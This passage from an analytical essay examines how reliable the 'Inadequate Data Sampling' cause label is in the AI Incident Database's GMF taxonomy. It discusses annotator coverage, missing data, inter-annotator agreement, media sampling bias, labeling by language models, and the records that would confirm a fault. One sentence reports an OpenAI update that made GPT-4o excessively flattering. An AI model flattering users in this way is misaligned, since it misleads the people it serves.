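To check an annotator's judgment about the cause of an incident, other annotators could label the same incident independently, or somebody could compare the label with the findings of a later investigation. Pittaras and McGregor report neither check for GMF, so trust in the Inadequate Data Sampling label has to rest on how the annotators work, what information they have and how they record their doubts.

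### How much annotators have labeled

The pilot's annotators, machine learning and AI safety specialists with PhD-level expertise, labeled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They marked 51% of their labels as *potential*. That figure includes labels for goals and methods, so the share for failure causes alone is probably higher. The published averages imply about 304 labels in all, 49 of them for goals. If every goal label was *known*, 156 of the 255 labels for methods and failure causes, or 61%, were *potential*.

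By 2024, the 188 labeled incidents made up about a quarter of the database, according to figures in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Labeling seems to have stalled since. The AI Incident Database's GMF page showed the same counts for its most common failure labels in July 2026 as its French version did in November 2025. The page shows only the top five labels in each field, so annotators could have added rarer ones, including Inadequate Data Sampling, without changing what it displays. The database has kept growing, and MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that classifies 1,600 of its incidents. If about 188 of them have GMF labels, coverage is back to roughly 12%.

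Pittaras and McGregor estimate that labeling an incident takes three to five minutes once the necessary labels exist, so the remaining 1,400 or so incidents would take between 70 and 120 hours. Labels assigned that quickly call for caution, because in five minutes an annotator can read a few news stories and choose plausible labels, but can't find out how a company collected its data.

GMF has also become less prominent on the site. In 2024, a feature called Risk Checklists used GMF to illustrate a system's risks by retrieving past incidents with similar goals, methods and failures. By July 2026 the feature was no longer in the site's menu, though it may still exist elsewhere. GMF was still on the AI Incident Database's list of applied taxonomies in September 2026. For new taxonomies, the database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) gives preference to contributors who will keep labeling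 new incidents, a standard that GMF doesn't currently appear to meet.

### Missing technical information

The most serious objection to the label is that annotators rarely know anything about the data. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public incident databases lack activity logs and system details. They discuss a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities and received the GMF label Distributional Bias. With more information, an investigator might learn, for example, whether the developer's instructions to human raters had skewed the feedback used in training, which is one of several explanations compatible with the label.

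Developers could supply the missing information, but they seldom do. In 2023, the database's editors began tagging official responses from the companies involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 163 reports tagged by March 2025 and found that 97% didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. In the few that did, the companies didn't say what they had learned or would change.

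Richards and colleagues also write that no incident has speculative labels from experts, which appears to conflict with the 188 incidents labeled under GMF. They worked from a table of incidents and a table of reports, so they may not have seen the classifications.

Even a developer with full access to a model can be unsure why it failed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the company could only hypothesize that several changes, which looked beneficial separately, had caused the problem together.

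Pittaras and McGregor respond to this objection with confidence levels and snippets. The confidence levels record doubt well but don't reduce it, and the two don't test whether *known* labels are right more often than *potential* ones. Researchers could test this on incidents that official investigators later examined. Annotators who hadn't seen the findings could label those incidents from the early press coverage, and researchers could then count how many labels the investigators' evidence supported.

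Snippets show what the annotator relied on, which is useful when the passage is about the data. But a passage that only describes the failure supports Generalization Failure just as well as Inadequate Data Sampling.

### Earlier guesses and annotator agreement

GMF annotators consult the failure labels on similar past incidents. This is sensible if those labels are mostly right, because a common cause of past failures is a good candidate for the cause of a new one. If the labels are guesses, the annotator may mistake them for evidence.

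Suppose that sampling faults cause 20% of translation failures, and that a certain remark in a news story is twice as likely to appear when sampling is at fault as when it isn't. Given the remark, the chance of a sampling fault is:

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 33%

That is too low for "probably". Suppose earlier annotators had guessed at a sampling fault in half of the comparable incidents. An annotator who took 50% as the starting point would reach (0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1), or 67%, and could assign the label as *potential*. The next annotator would then find one more incident with the label, even though nobody had learned anything about any system's data. Annotators who reason informally can make the same mistake.

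The reply to this objection is that labels can be revised. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents* describes how annotators and editors can raise or lower a label's confidence level over time. This helps only if people return to old incidents, and the unchanged counts suggest that few have done so recently. Correcting one incident also doesn't correct later labels that relied on it, and editors can find those labels only if annotators named the past incidents in their comments.

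Independent labeling would at least show whether different experts draw the same conclusion. Pittaras and McGregor mention annotator agreement as a possible requirement for later, research-grade versions of the data, but they give no agreement figure for the pilot. They also plan to show new annotators the labels others have assigned. This may produce better-considered labels, but any resulting agreement is weaker evidence because the annotators will have influenced each other.

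With a rare label, researchers would also have to correct for agreement that arises by chance. Suppose two annotators each attach Inadequate Data Sampling to 5 of 100 incidents and have 2 in common. They agree on only 2 of the 8 incidents that either of them labeled, but on 94 of the full 100, because neither labeled the other 92. If each had picked 5 incidents at random, they would still have agreed on an average of 90.5. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is (94 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

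Overlapping labels make annotators more likely to disagree, since one may choose Inadequate Data Sampling where another chooses Limited Dataset. Pittaras and McGregor hoped to build a hierarchy later from independently assessed annotations, so this objection to GMF remains unresolved. A researcher could partly avoid the problem by combining the data-related labels and asking only whether annotators suspected a fault in the data, but would then not learn which fault they suspected.

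Experience with another taxonomy suggests that annotators would still disagree in some cases even with better definitions. CSET repeatedly refined the definitions, examples and procedures of its harm taxonomy, which reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it. Those annotators were classifying harms, which news stories usually describe in more detail than causes.

### Incidents without a technical fault

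Applying GMF means assuming that something went wrong technically, but an AI system can do harm while working as intended. CSET classified a random sample of 200 incidents and linked only 89 to AI failures, a broad category that includes errors, malfunctions and biased output. For 48 others, it couldn't tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. That is arguably easier to determine than whether a training set was representative.

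Misuse is especially common with generative AI. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analyzed 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar database, and could assign several kinds of failure to each. They recorded 198 cases of malicious use but only 25 of poor-quality training data. The second category covers data that over-represent some kinds of content, reflect social biases or contain bad information, so at most 25 of the recorded cases involve sampling faults. Li and colleagues warn that reports probably understate problems in design and development, partly because companies have no duty to publish what they find.

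*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents* responds that annotators needn't apply GMF to incidents without technical failings. This is reasonable, since an annotator shouldn't have to find a flaw in the training data when a fraudster makes a convincing fake video. But it makes a missing label even harder to interpret, because the annotator may have judged GMF irrelevant or never looked at the incident. A "no technical fault identified" label would separate some of these cases.

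The incidents with GMF labels also seem to differ from the database as a whole. Their most common *known* goals are autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, and face recognition, with 24. In MIT's classification of the full database, the most common purpose is generating deepfake videos, and about half of all incidents are intentional. A rate of sampling faults estimated from the GMF incidents could therefore be badly wrong for the rest of the database.

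### Why label counts are not failure rates

The AI Incident Database is an unrepresentative sample of AI incidents. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant built up the early collection by searching Google for known incidents and reading relevant links from the first three pages of results. The page advises readers to treat the database as representative of "public incidents", not of everything that has gone wrong in the industry.

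Later submissions have their own biases. Richards and colleagues note that the reports are almost all in English, that the press favors surprising or controversial stories, and that a handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. They found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and suspect that a small team of editors may account for much of the attention to police technology.

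Suppose, for example, that sampling faults cause 200 of 1,000 incidents, but the press covers 2% of those and 10% of the rest. The database would receive 4 incidents with sampling faults and 80 without, so the share with sampling faults would appear to be about 5% instead of 20%. If annotators recognized only half of the sampling faults, the apparent share would fall to about 2.4%. The database could also overstate the share, because journalists might be particularly interested in systems that fail one ethnic group, and annotators might suspect the training data whenever a system does.

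Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give a failure rate, which also requires the number of systems or uses. Fifty failures are 5% of 1,000 systems but 0.05% of 100,000. To test whether unrepresentative data makes harm more likely, researchers would also need to count the systems that had such data and caused no incident. Incidents also vary in scale, since a single record can cover one arrest or thousands of wrongful decisions.

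Combining databases makes the sample larger without making it representative. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) merged 9,705 press articles from three collections. All three depend on media coverage, and they define terms such as "incident" and "harm" differently, so a combined count may mix different kinds of events.

The label is more useful for finding examples than for counting them. A developer building a medical image classifier could look up incidents with the label and ask whether the same fault might occur in the new system. This can suggest a worthwhile test even when the label is wrong about what caused an incident.

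### Classification by language models

Language models could solve the coverage problem. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool behind MIT's tracker, which applies MIT's risk taxonomy instead of GMF. A model first summarizes the reports on an incident, identifies the harms and assigns risk categories. It then rates the severity of each harm from the structured summary alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The tool also stores a short justification for every decision and assesses whether the reports contain enough information to classify the incident reliably.

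Spot checks in 2025 suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. MIT now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. Newer models may well do better. But these results concern risks and harms, which the reports usually describe. Popchanovska and colleagues also used a language model, in their case to extract the measures taken after an incident, and found them in 6,893 (71%) of their articles. News stories often mention that a company withdrew a product or that a regulator fined it, but much less often mention which cases were missing from a training set.

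A language model that read only the press coverage of an incident would lack the same information as a human annotator. It could apply a definition more consistently across 1,600 incidents, but its guesses could still be wrong, and a model trained on existing GMF labels would learn the earlier annotators' habits as well as their knowledge. The most valuable feature to copy from Mylius's tool is probably its check for adequate information. For many incidents, a well-designed classifier would have to report that the sources don't show whether inadequate data sampling was a cause.

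### Records that would confirm a sampling fault

Ezell and colleagues list the information investigators need to trace an incident to its causes. Their framework is for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, but many of the same records would help in investigating other AI systems. They include non-representative training data among the possible causes. The table adapts their list to a suspected sampling fault and adds the records needed specifically to investigate one.

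| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Sources, dates and selection rules for the training and test data | How cases entered the data, and which ones the developers left out |
| Counts of the cases met in use, by type | What the target population looked like |
| Exact model version and change log | Whether the system involved had learned from the data in question |
| The input and output from the incident | Which kind of case failed |
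| Test results for each type of case | Whether errors were concentrated among under-represented cases |
| Access to the model and its training code | Whether different data would have prevented the error |

In a retraining test, the corrected training set should be the same size as the original, since otherwise an improvement might come from having more data. Investigators should also retrain several times on each set, because two models trained on identical data can differ by chance. If the error regularly disappeared with the corrected set and persisted with the original, an annotator would have good grounds for a *known* label.

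Much of this wouldn't require a company to publish its data. Counts by source and type of case would often be enough to reveal a skewed sample, and investigators could examine the model confidentially. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest that incident reports contain the less sensitive details and that developers keep the rest for investigators who ask.

However, developers would have to keep the records long enough, because the input that caused an incident could otherwise be gone before anyone investigated. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for nothing to be stored.

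CSET recommends a mandatory reporting system that collects detailed information about the AI involved. This would probably improve the label's reliability more than any change to the taxonomy, since annotators could work from evidence about the data. But *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents* points out that some systems don't log enough to reconstruct a failure and that logs can be corrupted or destroyed, so in some cases even a cooperative developer may be unable to supply that evidence.
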